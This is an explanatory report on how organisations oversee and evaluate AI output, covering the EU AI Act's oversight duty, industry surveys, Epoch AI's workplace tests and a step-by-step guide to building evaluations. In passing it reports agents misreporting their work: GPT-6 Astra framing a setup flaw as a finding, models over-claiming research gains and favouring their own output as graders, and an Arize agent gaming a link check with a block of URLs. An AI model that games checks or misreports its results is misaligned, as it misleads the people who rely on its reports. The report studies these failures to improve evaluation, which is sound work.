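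The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

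Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they doubt that a duty to make people aware of it is enough. The trained physicians still scored worse when given faulty AI advice, which is a reason to share that doubt.

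Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Article 14 makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign people with the necessary skills, yet workloads and incentives can also cause over-reliance. Enforcement is also difficult, because an authority can't easily prove that an overseer relied too much on the system if nobody knows the right decision. Planted errors would partly solve this problem, since their right answers are known in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on the bias.

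The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in employment and education, which the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls stand-alone, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But if such a system is meant for public authorities, its developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

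## What organisations report: surveys and case studies

The EU has postponed its oversight duty, so for now companies largely decide how much AI output to check. Several surveys have asked companies about their habits and policies, but the answers don't show whether the checking works, because a respondent can report that staff review every output without knowing how many errors the staff miss.

### How much AI output people check

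For *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. Those whose organisations used generative AI estimated how much of its output employees reviewed before use, for example before a customer saw a chatbot's answer. Some 27% said employees reviewed all of it, and about as many said employees reviewed a fifth of it or less.

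A company that reports reviewing a low share of replies may still be careful. It might read every reply about patient data and almost none that confirm an appointment, so people see nearly all the risky cases. Another company might report 100% because a salesperson clicks "approve" on every draft, at a rate of 40 an hour.

People in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees review everything. Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell, both in that sector, had review procedures before their errors became public, so a partner at either firm could have truthfully told McKinsey that staff check the output.

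McKinsey's next survey, *The state of AI in 2025*, had 1,993 respondents. McKinsey classed about 6% of them as "high performers" because they said that AI had brought their organisation significant value and at least 5% of its operating profit. Of these, 65% said their organisation had a defined process for deciding how and when people must validate a model's output, compared with 23% of the other respondents.

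The survey can't show that validation makes AI profitable. A company that uses AI heavily has more reason to write down rules for checking it, whatever the effect on profit. The same person also reported the profit and the process, and someone enthusiastic about the company's AI programme may overstate both. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in finding that successful adopters follow the practices it recommends.

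### How developers of AI agents test them

McKinsey's respondents were mostly people who run or work in businesses that use AI. Two other surveys, sent to people who build AI agents, covered evaluations as well as review.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About 52% of respondents said their organisation runs offline evaluations, which test the agent on a fixed set of cases before a release. About 37% said it runs online evaluations, which grade the agent's work on real requests as it happens. Far more, 89%, could observe what their agents did, for example by reading a log of each step. Many teams therefore had the data to build an evaluation but had not built one.

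LangChain also asked respondents how they grade. About 60% named human review and 53% named AI graders. Respondents could choose more than one method, so the two groups can overlap.

LangChain sells tools for logging and evaluating agents, and it surveyed people it could reach, many of them at small technology companies. People who care about evaluation are more likely to answer questions about it. If 40% of all teams test their agents, and those teams are twice as likely to respond, the survey will report that 57% do (0.8 / 1.4). This error would come entirely from who responded, so it would remain even if every answer was honest and the sample was larger.

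The second survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), is academic. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use. They report that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure covers only agents already in use, so it is based on fewer than 306 answers. They also found that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, so people are often involved in the work as well as the grading.

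Only a quarter of the 20 teams interviewed had built their own benchmark. The others relied on methods such as A/B tests and feedback from experts or users. As a result, many of these teams would struggle to tell whether a new model was better than the old one until people had used it.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Interest of the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, March 2025 | 1,491 people in business, 101 countries | 27% say employees review all generative AI output before use | Sells advice on adopting AI |
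| McKinsey, November 2025 | 1,993 people in business, 105 countries | 65% of high performers and 23% of others have defined rules for human validation | Sells advice on adopting AI |
| LangChain, late 2025 | 1,340 people, many of them at technology companies | 52% run offline evaluations; 60% use human review and 53% AI graders | Sells evaluation tools |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2025 | 306 practitioners, plus interviews with 20 teams | 74% depend primarily on human evaluation | Academic research, with some authors in industry |

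The surveys give different figures for human review because McKinsey asked how much output people see before it goes out, while the developer surveys covered how teams judge quality. "Human in the loop" can refer to either job: a salesperson approving a draft, or an engineer reading 50 old drafts to compare two versions of a system. The surveys are also between one and two and a half years old, and agents now do longer tasks, which makes both kinds of checking harder.

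None of the four surveys compared respondents' answers with what their organisations did. Finding out whether checking works requires examining the outputs, and a few organisations have published accounts of doing so.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, whose review of workplace benchmarks came up earlier, has published the most detailed of these accounts. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried in February 2026 to get AI agents to do three of his own tasks.

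Ho's reason was that GPT-5.2 had by then matched professionals on OpenAI's GDPval test, yet AI's effect on the economy was still small. Ho thinks this is because benchmarks have to be quick and cheap to run, so their designers choose clean tasks with clear endings, unlike much real work. Ho proposed giving up some rigour for realism by taking tasks that people at an organisation actually do and having those people judge the results.

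The standard was whether Ho would use the output. All three attempts fell short of it, in different ways.

- **A web page for an economic model.** Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to rebuild an interactive page for a model with more than forty parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original.
- **A newsletter article.** Claude Opus 4.5 received the data and wrote an article that Ho had already written himself. After two rounds of feedback, with around forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.
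- **Publishing an article.** OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text into the newsletter's publishing system but made up the footnotes. A person needs about two hours for the whole job.

The web page looked finished, so a reader who didn't compare its predictions with the original's could have accepted it. The article shows that a partly correct AI draft can save no time, because checking and repairing it can take as long as writing from scratch. Ho made forty comments before deciding that repairing the draft wouldn't be faster.

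Ho also recorded forecasts, giving AI a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026, and an even chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. One person's judgement of three tasks isn't much evidence about AI in general, but the tasks were specific enough that Ho could repeat them with later models and check the forecasts.

### Eleven tasks at the standard for employees

In October 2026 Epoch published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, whose set-up Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

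*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether Epoch could hand over tasks to AI models. Epoch's staff wrote a rubric for each task from the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and people graded the results by hand. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

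A mark of 65% here means unacceptable work. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. Somebody would still have had to find and fix each mistake.

The 65% score may also overstate how close the models are to doing the job, because they may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones. In research design, for instance, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. The last few points can also be the hardest to gain, because the output has to meet all the criteria at once. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts. To produce acceptable work half the time, it would have to meet each criterion about 97% of the time. Real failures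 tend to cluster, so these figures are too pessimistic, but a model can still have a high average score and a low rate of usable work.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. Their explanation is plausible for work like Epoch's, but eleven tasks from one small research organisation are weak evidence about the whole economy, where many employers would accept a rougher chart or a duller report.

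Employees may also miss the standard on their first attempt. Ho gets plenty of comments on a draft before publishing it, but the models in October had one attempt and no comments. A fairer comparison would have someone grade an employee's first attempt against the same rubric without knowing who produced it. EuroExec made such a comparison, and people met its demanding standard on most problems.

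### A setup flaw that became a finding

One failure in the October test would have been very hard to see from the finished report. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment measuring the abilities of other AI models. It set too low a limit on how many tokens (short pieces of text) each model could produce, so in 22% of the runs the model being tested could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

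The mistake could easily change a conclusion. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly when it has enough tokens, but its answers are so long that it runs out on 22% of them. If the blank answers count as wrong and fall evenly across the questions, A scores 62%. Model B, which gets 70% right and never reaches the limit, would then look better. A reader of the report would see a clear result with a sensible explanation, and no sign that the token limit had affected it.

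An agent's report on its own work can therefore mislead even when the agent is not biased in its own favour. Astra misunderstood what had happened in the experiment, and this misunderstanding affected both how it ran the experiment and how it interpreted the results. A second AI model that read only the report would probably have accepted the finding too. A person or model that opened the raw results would have found the blank answers and could have asked why there were so many.

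Epoch has also seen over-confident reports in its InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent new training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a human-designed method, and its subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

### Two kinds of chart

Epoch's results on charts depended heavily on the exact task. For one graphic-design task, the models received many examples of Epoch's style. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too full of information to communicate much. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

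Yet Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work. This is the only handover among the results. It followed from a decision about one narrow task, and a single score for "graphic design" would have hidden the model's success at that task.

Mantell and Stewart describe the same split more generally. The best models did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Models with openly available weights struggled even with the clearly defined work. The researchers concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch".

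Removing a task that AI can do makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it affects how to read the scores. The finding that no model met the standard on any remaining task is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. Removing the task also makes progress look slower. If a model scores 100% on one task and averages 65% on 11 others, its overall average is about 68%. Without the first task, the average falls to 65%, although the model hasn't changed.

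Even without this selection, failure on all 11 tasks would leave a lot of doubt, because a model that could do 20% of Epoch's tasks acceptably would fail 11 randomly chosen ones about 9% of the time. For the same reason, the scheduling company shouldn't conclude from a dozen failed e-mails that no kind of e-mail is ready for automation.

### The November results

Within a month, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The two leaders were no longer level, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

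These two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many public benchmarks. An organisation choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either, but Epoch's own tasks separated them by 17 points. This is the best argument in the case for testing models on an organisation's own work, though it rests on only 11 tasks. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, 11 tasks would estimate the average gap only to within about 13 points either way. That would be enough to show which model was ahead on this kind of work, but not by how much.

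Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre but didn't meet the standard for employees, so whether their work was "good enough" depended on whom Epoch compared them with. An organisation that already pays contractors for such work might reasonably give the models some of it, unless it expects the quality of its own staff.

On research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Professionals in the field set the standard in this study, whereas other AI models set it in the clinical study.

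The preference may not be for the model's own work in particular. A model might prefer any AI-written report to one by a person because of its familiar style or its length. The control that Roytburg's team used would help settle this. The cause makes little practical difference to an organisation deciding whether to replace a person's work. If Epoch had let the models grade these comparisons, it would have concluded that they already outperformed its staff.

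Epoch's graders aren't neutral either. They were judging whether software could do their own jobs, which may have made them strict, and a rubric written by the people who normally do a task may favour their way of doing it. Having people from outside the team grade some of the outputs, without knowing which ones humans had produced, would check for both biases.

### Morgan Stanley and GitHub

Most published accounts of how companies test AI come from the companies that sell it. One of the best known is *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, a customer story on OpenAI's website. The bank's wealth-management division built an assistant that answers financial advisers' questions from its internal research and documents.

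According to the story, Morgan Stanley tested the assistant on its own use cases before releasing it. In one evaluation, advisers and prompt engineers (staff who write the model's instructions) graded the model's document summaries for accuracy and coherence. The team adjusted the instructions in response. It also reruns a set of sample questions every day to check whether a change has made any answers worse.

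These are sensible practices, and the people grading included those who would use the tool. But the story's most prominent figure, that more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant, measures adoption rather than accuracy. Advisers may use it because it is usually right, or because it is much quicker than searching through documents. The story is evidence that Morgan Stanley runs evaluations, but only weak evidence of how well the assistant performs on them, because OpenAI published the story to attract other customers.

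GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, described its tests in *How we evaluate AI models and LLMs for GitHub Copilot* (2025). Copilot is a programming assistant that can run on models from several developers, and GitHub uses the tests to decide which to offer. This account is promotional too, since GitHub sells Copilot, but it gives more detail about the method.

GitHub runs more than 4,000 offline tests. In some of them, it breaks around 100 working codebases and counts how many a model can repair. Each codebase's own tests show whether the repair works, so no one has to judge it. GitHub also asks models more than 1,000 technical questions. An AI grader marks the answers, and staff regularly audit the grader to check whether it still agrees with human reviewers. Employees also try new models in their own work before customers get them.

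GitHub compares models from competing developers, and its AI grader also comes from an AI developer. As in the earlier example of two equally good systems, GitHub would therefore need to audit the grader separately for each model it is considering.

### How the cases compare

| | Epoch AI | Morgan Stanley | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the account | The organisation that ran the test | OpenAI, the vendor | GitHub, which sells the product |
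| Who or what graded | People, by hand | Advisers and prompt engineers | Programmed tests, plus an AI grader that staff audit |
| Size | 11 tasks for each of six models | Sample questions, rerun daily | More than 4,000 offline tests |
| Decision | Automate part of basic chart-making; keep the other tasks with people | Release the assistant and adjust its instructions | Which models to offer in Copilot |
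| What the figures leave open | How long people would need to repair the failed work | How often the assistant's answers are wrong | Whether the AI grader is equally strict with every developer's model |

The number of test items depends on how they are graded. GitHub can run thousands of tests because a computer grades most of them, while Epoch's staff had to read, click through and judge every output. Epoch's test would be too small to detect a slight decline reliably after a software update, but GitHub's larger one would be poorly suited to judging whether a research report had missed the point.

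The decisions also carried different risks. If Epoch's automated charts are worse than expected, a colleague will probably notice before publication. But a Morgan Stanley adviser who relies on a wrong summary may pass the error on to a client, who cannot check it against the bank's documents. The test for the bank's assistant should therefore measure the share of wrong answers that advisers fail to notice. Neither the grades on the summaries nor the number of teams using the assistant shows this.

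## How an organisation builds its own evaluation

Epoch, Morgan Stanley and GitHub tested AI on their own work, and three guides explain how other organisations can do the same. OpenAI's November 2025 primer for business leaders divides the job into specifying what good work looks like, measuring the system against that standard and improving the system. Anthropic's January 2026 guide covers similar material in more detail for engineers. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (2026) answer questions that came up while they taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers.

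OpenAI and Anthropic earn more when companies adopt AI, and Husain and Shankar sell a course, so all of them have a commercial interest in the advice they give. A good evaluation can still hurt a vendor's sales, for example by showing that a rival's model does the job better. But OpenAI's list of responses to a failed test includes better instructions, different data access and a revised evaluation, but not dropping the system. The advice also rests mostly on experience rather than experiments, and OpenAI concedes that "definitive processes have yet to emerge".

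Suppose an online shop wants an AI system to answer refund requests. The table combines the advice into ten steps and separates the work from the decisions that need a manager's authority.

| Step | Work for experts and engineers | Decision for a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose | Put it in plain words | What the system is for |
| 2. Name an owner | Advise on who knows the work best | Which expert has the last word on quality |
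| 3. Map the decisions | List every choice the system makes | Which choices AI may make at all |
| 4. Read 50 to 100 early outputs | Note whatever looks wrong | How much expert time to spend |
| 5. Count the error types | Sort the notes and count | What each error costs, and which are intolerable |
| 6. Build the reference set | Collect cases and approve answers | How to settle disputes about policy |
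| 7. Write the rubric | Turn error types into criteria | What counts as good enough |
| 8. Test the AI grader | Compare its verdicts with experts' | How many bad passes are acceptable |
| 9. Set the launch threshold | Report the estimate and its margin | The threshold, and who may stop a launch |
| 10. Sample live output and update | Read, relabel and retest | When to pause or withdraw the system |

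### Purpose, owner and decisions

The purpose should fit into a sentence or two. A reply that talks a customer out of a refund the shop owes is a failure if the purpose is to settle requests correctly, but a success if it is to keep refund costs down. An engineer shouldn't have to choose between those purposes.

OpenAI wants a small team of technical staff and subject experts to own the evaluation together. Husain and Shankar prefer to give a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the last word, because one person's verdicts are more consistent and a team can get stuck in disagreement. But the evaluation will then miss whatever that person misses. As a check, Anthropic suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a test case. The shop could name its head of customer service as owner and have a second person label some of the same replies.

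The owner and the engineers then list the choices the system makes. It has to find the right order, decide whether the policy covers the request, work out the amount, decide whether to pass the case to a person, and write the reply. Each choice can go wrong separately, and some don't need an AI grader to check them. In Anthropic's example of a refund system, code confirms that the system checked the customer's identity and paid no more than $100, while an AI grader judges whether the reply was clear and showed empathy. A leader should set limits like the $100 maximum.

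### Reading outputs before writing rules

Error analysis means reading a system's outputs, sorting the failures into types and counting them. OpenAI suggests doing this with 50 to 100 outputs from an early version. Husain and Shankar start with about 100 and have a person read at least the first 30 without AI help, because a model's early suggestions can lead the reader to overlook problems the model failed to detect.

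The notes should cover anything that makes a reply less useful, including faults that have nothing to do with the model. *Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that tested a chatbot for answering staff questions and traced many of its wrong answers to faulty updates of company data, which a better model wouldn't have fixed.

Suppose the shop's expert reads 100 early replies and finds 27 with one error each. The expert counts the errors, and a leader puts a cost on them.

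| Error | Replies | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt tone | 14 | $2 | $28 |
| Return address missing | 8 | $10 | $80 |
| Promises a refund the shop doesn't owe | 4 | $80 | $320 |
| Refuses a refund the law requires | 1 | $400 | $400 |

The shop knows least about its rarest error, which is also the one that costs it the most. If the error appears once in 100 replies, its true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 5%. An error that occurs in 1% of replies has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. OpenAI therefore advises adding rare but costly cases to the test, and inventing them if necessary. Chowdhury and Kumar recommend starting with red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail.

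The guides disagree about whether tests should come before the system. Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes tests for planned abilities, then works until the system passes them. Husain and Shankar advise against this in most cases because nobody can predict how a language model will fail. They would write tests only for errors they have seen. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) calls writing a rubric before looking at data a common mistake.

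The gap is smaller than it sounds. Anthropic also draws its first test cases from real failures, and Husain and Shankar make an exception for rules that are clear from the start, such as a ban on mentioning competitors. The shop could write a test for its $100 limit on the first day, but it might not think to test for a missing return address until it had seen that failure.

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, complain that many evaluation tools steer users towards generic measures before they have read their own data. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tried an Anthropic product on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The product suggested several possible failures and prompted him and a colleague to pick one before they had read any of the conversations. It then combined four different checks in a single test. But it found real problems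 that other automatic tools had missed. Husain offers competing tools, and he expected Anthropic to revise its product after his feedback. A sensible compromise is to let such a tool propose failures and have an expert confirm them in the conversations.

### The reference set and the rubric

A reference set contains example requests with replies or verdicts that the experts have approved. OpenAI suggests dozens of examples. Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple cases are enough at first, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. With 50 cases, a measured pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a set of this size can show a large improvement but not a small one.

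The cases have to include requests the shop should refuse. If the shop owed a refund in every case, a system that paid everybody would score 100%. Anthropic also wants a known good answer for every case, to prove that a system can pass it. When a capable model tries a case many times and always fails, the case is probably faulty.

Engineers should run each case several times, because the system may answer differently each time. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts. It will get all three of three attempts right only 42% of the time, so if three customers send the shop the same question, at least one will probably get a bad reply.

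The rubric turns the error types into criteria. Husain and Shankar recommend marking each criterion pass or fail instead of scoring it from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose middle scores. AI graders also tended towards middle scores on the university essays. Husain and Shankar also recommend giving each type of failure its own AI grader, which makes disagreements with the experts easier to trace, though RAND's experiment is a reason to test whether splitting the work improves accuracy.

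OpenAI warns that rubrics can put too much weight on superficial features. For example, a reply can meet the criterion "shows empathy" with a stock apology. *How we used evals and an AI agent*, by Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, describes an AI agent that was improving a newsletter generator. One check required the newsletter to include all the links from its sources. The agent added a block of 20 web addresses at the end, and every check passed. A person rejected the result because no reader would want the list.

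A grader's verdicts may also depend too little on the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on how graders use rubrics, reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 17% did for answers by Gemma and 32% for answers by Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The shop can run the same test without expert labels by changing "gives the return address" to "doesn't give the return address" and checking whether the verdicts flip.

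### Testing the AI grader

Before measuring the grader, engineers have to decide what information to give it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied this on seven public collections. On one of them, graders had to identify claims that a source document didn't support. Three graders given only the claims scored between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing would score 50%. When also given the source, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. Paying more than ten times as much for a grader didn't make up for leaving out the source.

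The shop's grader therefore needs the refund policy and the customer's order. A reference answer is not always a good substitute. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, putting a correct reference summary next to the source removed 82% of the precision that the source had added. On questions with one right answer, a reference helped. A refund has one correct amount but many acceptable wordings, so it may be best to show the grader only the amount, not a complete reference reply. These effects may differ on other tasks. Of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues wrote down in advance and tested, only 32 came out as strongly as predicted.

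Experts then have to label replies. Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure that needs an AI grader. Engineers can include 10% to 20% of the labelled replies as examples in the grader's instructions and use another 40% to 45% to refine those instructions. They keep the rest for one final test, because a grader tuned on a set of replies will look better on that set than on new ones.

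Rewriting a rubric until several AI graders agree may not bring them closer to human experts, so an organisation still needs human labels to check them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this kind of rewriting with five graders from three companies. A model rewrote the criteria on which the graders disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

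Now suppose the shop's experts label 200 replies that nobody used to tune the grader, and find 150 good and 50 bad. The grader passes 144 of the good ones (96%) and 15 of the bad ones (30%). It then marks 1,000 new replies and passes 850. The correction for an unreliable grader gives the share of good replies as

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.30}{0.96 - 0.30} \approx 0.83$$

| | Good replies | Bad replies | Total |
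|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Grader rejects | 33 | 117 | 150 |
| Total | 833 | 167 | 1,000 |

The reported 85% is close to the corrected 83% because the grader's wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out, but about one in 17 of its passes is wrong.

These numbers are rough. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend puts the share of good replies between about 77% and 90%. The false pass rate is less certain because it comes from only 50 bad replies. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be from 17% to 43%. Across that range, between about 24 and 89 bad replies would be marked as passes. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 320 bad replies. If a quarter of replies are bad, the experts would have to read about 1,300 replies to find that many.

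Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to get more from a fixed number of labels. Experts label a pilot of perhaps ten good and ten bad outputs, and the grader's errors on these show how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad outputs. If the shop wants to know the overall share of good refund replies, the best division of 200 labels would be about 64 bad and 136 good. If it cares more about how many bad replies the grader passes, the best division would be about 120 bad and 80 good. However, nobody knows which replies are bad until someone has read them. The shop could take bad ones from customer complaints, but then it would measure the grader only on errors that customers notice.

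Husain and Shankar think the same model can usually both write and grade, provided its verdicts closely match the experts'. That is reasonable for the shop's own system, because the labels will reveal any leniency towards the model's own replies, and the 30% already includes it. But skipping the labels would be unwise, given how leniently GPT-5 graded its own programs. Comparing the shop's system with one built on another model would require labels for the other system too.

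### Why experts revise their standard while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that a leader can approve the rubric once and never return to it, even after the grader has passed its test. Shankar also co-wrote *AI Evals*, so that guide's advice to read first and write rules later is partly her own conclusion from this study.

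Nine people who build products with language models spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen to evaluate GPT-3.5's attempts to list the well-known people and organisations mentioned in 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, collects a person's grades and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. The participants needed criteria to start grading, but they also worked out their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

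Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants started by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One participant failed some outputs only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing they were bad.

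Participants also meant different things by the same words. They all wanted a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the system to ignore a company mentioned only as "#Nike", while another wanted the company listed without the "#" sign. Both got the same programmed check, which looked for the sign, so it matched only one participant's intention.

The study was small. The researchers recruited participants through Twitter, and most worked on a task that wasn't their own. The study also doesn't show how much the changes in criteria would have altered a system's score. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after a few hours. Participants changed them in response to what the model produced, so a new model or new instructions could start the process again. They also cite research on teachers, who revise their marking schemes as they see more of their students' mistakes.

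The refund replies show how much a small revision can matter. Suppose that ten of the 150 good replies correctly refuse a refund but don't mention that the customer could exchange the item. After reading several of these, the expert decides that they should fail. The grader had passed all ten. The sample now contains 140 good replies, of which the grader passed 134, and 60 bad ones, of which it passed 25. Although the replies and the grader haven't changed, the grader's false pass rate rises from 30% to 42%. The corrected share of good replies among the 1,000 falls from 83% to 80%, and the number of bad replies that the grader passed rises from about 50 to about 83.

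An AI grader can apply the old rule to a million replies without revealing that the rule was incomplete. It might flag the missing exchange offer, but it has no authority to decide whether the shop should offer one. So the expert has to keep reading replies, and each revision requires relabelling the affected ones, rewriting the rubric and testing the grader again.

Revising a rubric is also risky, because a team can relax its standard until the system passes. When the two participants went from requiring all proper nouns to requiring most, they may have corrected a rule that was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. The shop can reduce this risk by recording the reason for each change and scoring the old and new versions of the system under the same rubric. Whoever approves rubric changes also shouldn't be trying to meet a launch date.

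Letting a model choose the criteria instead doesn't seem to produce better checks. Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen, using criteria they had approved themselves, against a fully automatic tool. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while the other tool's nine checks caught 49%. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs. The models were old, and the researchers had graded the outputs themselves, which may have helped them choose good criteria.

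### What a bad reply costs

A leader now has to decide what to do with the 850 passes. If a member of staff takes three minutes to read a reply, at $40 an hour, reading all 850 would take 42.5 hours and cost $1,700. If five of the 50 bad replies refuse a refund the law requires and cost $400 each, and the other 45 cost $10 each on average, the bad replies would cost $2,450 in total.

Reading every reply that passed seems worthwhile only if the readers catch enough of the errors. They would have to prevent at least 69% of the errors' cost to recover the $1,700 spent on reading, and the physicians who reviewed AI drafts of patient messages caught only a third of the faulty ones. The result depends just as much on the false pass rate, which is uncertain. If there are 89 bad replies with the same mix of errors, they cost about $4,360, and readers need to prevent only 39% of that. If there are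 24, they cost less than $1,200, which is less than the cost of reading.

The leader could pay for more labels to narrow the range, but it is cheaper to have staff read only the passes that refuse a refund. If 170 of the 850 passes do so, reading them costs $340, and catching three of the five unlawful refusals would save $1,200. This works because some types of error cost far more than others, so a leader has to estimate the cost of each type separately. Either way, somebody also has to deal with the 150 replies that the grader rejected.

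A calculation like this can leave out the customer, because someone who accepts an unlawful refusal and never complains costs the shop nothing. A leader should therefore name some errors as intolerable, whatever they cost the company. No sample can prove that such an error never happens. If experts read 200 replies and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. For an intolerable error, the shop needs a check on every case. It could have a person read every refusal, or leave refusals to people altogether.

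In its primer, OpenAI tells leaders to decide where precision is essential, where they can be flexible and how to balance speed against reliability. It doesn't say who may stop a launch. The shop should choose that person early, preferably someone whose own targets don't depend on launching.

The organisation should also set the launch threshold before it sees the results. Suppose the shop requires 80% good replies, and the estimate is 83% with an interval from 77% to 90%. The true share could be below the threshold, so the leader has to say in advance whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach 80%. Fiedler recommends reporting how many labels an estimate is based on, along with the grader's error rates and their intervals. With those figures, a leader can see that the 83% depends on the experts' verdicts on 200 replies.

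One average shouldn't decide a launch, because polite wording in hundreds of replies can make up for a few unlawful refusals. Husain and Shankar suggest reporting the checks that should block a release separately from those whose failure the company can tolerate. Within each group, they would count a reply as a success only if it passes every check. A slightly more accurate model may also be too slow or too expensive to use, as pointed out by Candelon and colleagues, three of whom have worked at or with the consulting firm BCG.

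### After the launch

OpenAI recommends logging the system's inputs, outputs and results, sampling the logs on a schedule and sending ambiguous or costly cases to an expert. The expert's verdicts then go into the reference set. Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 records a week, and at least 100 after any major change, such as a new model.

Weekly reading is good for finding new kinds of errors but poor for tracking how often errors happen. Suppose the shop's expert reads 20 random replies a week and raises an alarm if seven or more are bad. If 17% of all replies are bad, the expert would raise the alarm by chance in about 4% of weeks. If that share rose to 30%, the expert would still raise it in only 39% of weeks. To notice such a rise quickly, the shop would need a larger sample or an AI grader whose error rates have been measured recently.

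Tests also become less useful over time. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, some of the approved answers become wrong. If the system passes every case, the test can no longer show improvement. Anthropic keeps such cases as a regression test, which shows whether a change has broken something that used to work. Husain and Shankar would run expensive tests of this kind less often or retire them. Adding harder cases lowers the score even if the system is as good as before, so scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable.

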